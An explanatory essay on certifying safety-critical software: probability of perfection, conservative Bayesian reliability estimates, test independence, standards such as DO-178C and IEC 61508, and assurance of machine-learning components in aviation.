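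Aviation's own guidelines for airborne software, DO-178B (1992), had the same gap. They set 57 objectives for level C software, 65 for level B and 66 for level A, the most critical. Safety engineers associate these levels with failure rates of about 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby asked why eight more objectives should make level B software a hundred times more reliable than level C, and why a stricter measure of test coverage should do the same for level A.

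### From a proof to a probability

In 2000 Bev Littlewood, a reliability specialist at City University London, suggested that such evidence really supports the claim that a program may be perfect. A perfect program never fails, however long it runs. This is a stronger claim than correctness, because a correct program can still meet the wrong specification. The probability of perfection is an assessor's probability that the program contains no fault that could ever cause a failure. Littlewood and Rushby used it to connect proof with reliability:

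probability of failure on demand = probability of imperfection × probability of failure on demand if imperfect

If an assessor puts the chance that the software is imperfect at 1%, and thinks an imperfect version would fail once in 1,000 demands, the probability of failure on a given demand is one in 100,000. A proof lowers the chance of imperfection, while random testing mainly limits the failure rate, although a long run without failures also makes imperfection less likely. An assessor who is unsure of both factors can't just multiply two best guesses, because whatever makes a fault more likely may also make it more serious. A cautious assessor would assume that an imperfect version fails on every demand, which leaves a failure probability of at most 1%.

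A claim of perfection is especially useful for a system with a long life. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, considered a safety system that must survive all its demands with 99% confidence. For 100 demands, its probability of failure per demand must be about 10⁻⁴, and for 10,000 demands, about 10⁻⁶. But a 99% probability of perfection is enough for any number of demands.

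It also helps with backups, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs as the main program. Whether the backup is perfect does not depend on which input arrives. Littlewood and Rushby proved that the assessor can multiply the main program's failure probability by the backup's probability of imperfection, provided both numbers are known. If each is 10⁻⁴, the pair fails on average at most once in 100 million demands. This method suits a complex autopilot with a simple monitor, or a reactor with a simple second shutdown system.

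### What can undermine the proof

As a rough budget, Rushby proposed allotting most of the backup's 10⁻⁴ to mistranslated requirements and parts of the real system that the proof leaves out, and about a tenth to errors in the proof tool.

Engineers can reduce each danger. A specification that contradicts itself allows a proof of anything, but engineers can rule out contradictions by exhibiting a model that satisfies the specification. They can also challenge a specification by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it. Researchers who ran the first mechanical checks on a number of specifications, including some from industry, found flaws in most of them. Testing helps with omissions, and a small, separately verified checker can guard against a faulty prover.

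Rushby thought an assessor could plausibly get the risk from incorrect specifications down to about 10⁻⁴, and the risk from omissions down to a similar figure. Together these are already about twice the budget. Both figures are personal estimates, since nobody has examined tens of thousands of verified programs to see how many were imperfect.

He left the risk of wrong requirements out of the budget. He argued that a monitor's requirements come directly from the safety analysis of the whole system, so an error there would discredit much more than the proof. That is a reasonable division of labour, but by his own definition a program with the wrong requirements is not perfect. The certifier still has to account for that risk, which may well be the largest.

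### Taking the worst prior

An assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine a belief that the software is perfect with test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. Justifying a whole prior is difficult. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software, however, see few products and rarely learn those products' true failure rates.

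Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a probability p that the program is perfect, and the method finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the worst result. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that, in this case, the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure probability q. After t demands without failure, the expected probability of failure on the next one is

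(1 − p) × q × (1 − q)ᵗ / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ᵗ]

The numerator is the chance that the program is imperfect, passes all t tests and then fails. The denominator is the chance that it passes all t tests, whether or not it is perfect.

Suppose p is 90% and the program has handled 4,600 demands without failure. If q were one in a million, the expected failure probability would be only 10⁻⁷, because even an imperfect program would hardly ever fail. If q were one in 1,000, it would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed an imperfect program. The worst case is a q of about one in 4,400, which gives 8.5 × 10⁻⁶. An assessor who instead starts from a uniform prior, in which every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, gets 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ from the same tests, about 25 times the worst-case figure.

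The result depends heavily on p:

| Prior belief in perfection | Worst expected failure probability after 4,600 demands |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Raising p from 50% to 99% has the same benefit as running 346,000 tests instead of 4,600. It is therefore a serious objection that p is an assessor's judgement rather than an experimental result.

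One reply is that the uniform prior is also a judgement, and an odd one, because it implies even odds that carefully built safety software fails on more than half its demands. The conservative method at least reduces the judgement to one explicit number, which a certifier can dispute. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing that number on the record of earlier products from the same process, or on the share of faults that the verification steps usually catch. Both require knowing how many faults earlier products really had, which nobody can know for certain. They propose treating a product with a long clean record as having a failure probability very close to zero. This reduces the problem but still depends on the new product resembling the old ones.

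A high p alone might not satisfy a certifier. Strigini and Povyakalo note that 90% confidence in perfection would arguably meet the aviation rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the fleet's lifetime. But they thought people would probably find it unacceptable if the other 10% could mean a failure on one flight in a hundred. Testing has to limit that possibility, though it still cannot reach the strictest targets. Even with p at 90%, the formula requires about 39 million failure-free demands to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand.

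### When the tests are not independent

The formula assumes that each test is independent of the one before. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability*, considered an assessor who doubts this. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, every test repeats the result of the first, so a program that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. Something similar could happen in practice if the tests were all too easy, or if the program that checks the results missed the failures.

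In their example, the target is a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, and the assessor allows a 5% chance that successes and failures cluster. As tests pass, the assessor's confidence first rises, then falls toward zero. This counterintuitive result follows from the assumptions. Any imperfect program would eventually fail if the tests were independent, so after enough successes the only explanation left is that the tests are uninformative.

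Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, showed that more failure-free testing cannot destroy confidence in this way if the program may be perfect, because perfection is another explanation for the lack of failures. Confidence still has a limit. With 70% belief in perfection and a 5% suspicion of clustering, for example, confidence in the 10⁻⁴ target can never exceed about 93%. To go higher, the assessor needs evidence that the tests themselves are sound. Perhaps the best argument for combining proof and testing is that the proof protects the conclusion from a weakness that further testing cannot remove.

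*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a more general solution. It lets an assessor state probabilities for several ranges of the failure rate and account for failures during testing. In one example, the assessor wants 99% confidence that the software will handle its next 46 demands. A uniform prior requires 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor keeps only three of the probabilities that this prior implies, and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861. With one failure during testing, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320, respectively.

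So most of the first result's apparent strength came from the detailed shape of the prior, which few assessors could defend. In Strigini and Povyakalo's simpler version, a single failure reduces the guaranteed reliability to zero. Salako and Muhammad avoid this only if the assessor can also justify a belief that the software is very reliable even if it is imperfect. They accept that showing software meets the most extreme reliability targets would depend heavily on such prior beliefs.

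### What the rules accept

Certification standards differ on whether reliability figures count. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Applicants therefore cannot use reliability figures based on those levels the way they use hardware failure rates. The committee that wrote the standard also declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from development metrics, because it did not trust the available methods.

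IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing. An advisory annex lists how much failure-free operation would qualify existing software for each of four safety levels. At 99% confidence, software that acts only on demand needs 4,600 demands without failure for the second level and 460,000 for the highest. Software in continuous use needs 4.6 billion hours for the highest level, or more than half a million years.

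Testing is practical for the lower figures. The software-based protection system at the British nuclear plant Sizewell B had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, which about 4,600 random tests can support. The protection system rarely has to act, so each test can start from a fresh state. This makes it easier to defend the assumption that the tests are independent than it would be for an aircraft.

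Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that IEC 61508 is wrong to rely on these methods for most software. A program with a 16-bit counter might run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. One that mishandles 29 February could have run for 35,040 hours from March 2016 without a failure, then failed the next day. These examples undermine claims based on past service, but they are weaker objections to well-designed random tests, which would vary the date and the program's starting state. The test designer still has to know that both matter.

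Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on the record of DO-178B and its successor. In nearly 30 years, investigators had attributed no loss of an airliner in passenger service to a failure of software developed under these standards to implement its requirements. The weak point was the requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, where the software did what its specification required. The record is impressive, but it accumulates only after the software enters service. According to Zhao and colleagues, the Airbus A320 family had made some 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours, apparently without a critical failure of the flight control system. Even if the software had never changed, that would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

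Proof is better established in aviation, where DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows it to replace some tests. *Integrating Formal Program Verification with Testing* discusses when combining proof and testing is at least as strong as testing alone. Suppose engineers prove that a lander's guidance program is safe as long as the altitude is never negative, but only test the averaging program that supplies the altitude. If those tests miss the overflow, the averaging program can return −12,768 metres, and the proof no longer applies. The tests therefore have to check the proof's assumptions as well as the tested program's own results.

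### Lowry's route

Lowry's approach to certification relied on evidence that people and tools could examine, rather than on a probability. His group's code generator, Amphion/NAV, started from a description of a craft's sensors, their errors and their geometry. Its theorem prover built the core of each navigation program, which further transformations turned into C++.

The group produced the explanations that came with the code by attaching short English templates to the navigation rules that the prover used. For each part of the program, the system traced the proof back to the relevant rules and the specification, filled in the templates and joined them. Reviewers could read these explanations through links in the code. The group also had prototypes that generated test cases.

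These products address several of the dangers in Rushby's budget. A reviewer who reads the explanation may notice an error in the specification. Tests run the program on a real computer, and the annotations that the group was developing would let a separate tool check the code without relying on the generator. But if the specification omits something, the code, the explanation and the tests may all omit it too. The generated programs also called a library of mathematical routines, and a certifier would need separate evidence for that library. Lowry's method could make a DO-178 review easier and more thorough, but it gave no estimate of the probability that the finished program was perfect.

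### Components that learn from examples

All these methods need a statement of what the software should do. Machine-learning programs, which engineers train on examples, often lack one. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Goodloe calls a requirement an actionable specification if engineers can refine it into a precise relation between inputs and outputs. A program that recognises birds may have gigabytes of example pictures, but nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture one of a hummingbird.

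Without such a specification, a tester can check the program on labelled examples but cannot define the right answer for every new input. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because tests can easily activate every unit in a neural network without revealing much about its behaviour. Proof tools can usefully show that small changes to a particular image will not change the network's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. Goodloe adds that these tools have trouble with large networks.

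Belief in perfection is hard to justify here too. Salako and Zhao say nobody can expect the learned software in a self-driving car to be free of faults. An assessor would then have to set p to zero, and Strigini and Povyakalo's formula would give no useful limit on the failure probability.

Goodloe advises starting with learned components that have actionable specifications, such as collision avoidance, because engineers already know how to build those conventionally. Sometimes engineers can instead specify safe behaviour for the wider system. A simple monitor can check that a learned autopilot stays inside a permitted area, and Littlewood and Rushby's argument for two programs could then apply. No monitor of this kind can check whether the autopilot has recognised an object correctly.

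Lowry's old centre has continued this work. Brat's *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* lists more than ten tools, many of them for learned systems. One, FRET, translates restricted English into formal logic, which may help engineers who are reluctant to write requirements mathematically. It now also accepts requirements stated as probabilities. SafeDNN analyses neural networks, and AdaStress uses machine learning to search simulations for the most likely route to a failure. This finds faults well, but the search deliberately favours failures, so an engineer cannot treat its results as random tests when estimating a failure rate.

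Regulators do not yet have a settled standard to apply. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reported that the European Union's aviation regulator and the Swiss company Daedalean had defined an early framework called learning assurance. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on fuller guidelines, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish them in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed them as under development. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of mid-2027 for supporting material, including an analysis of what the guidelines leave open for systems that learn by trial and error.
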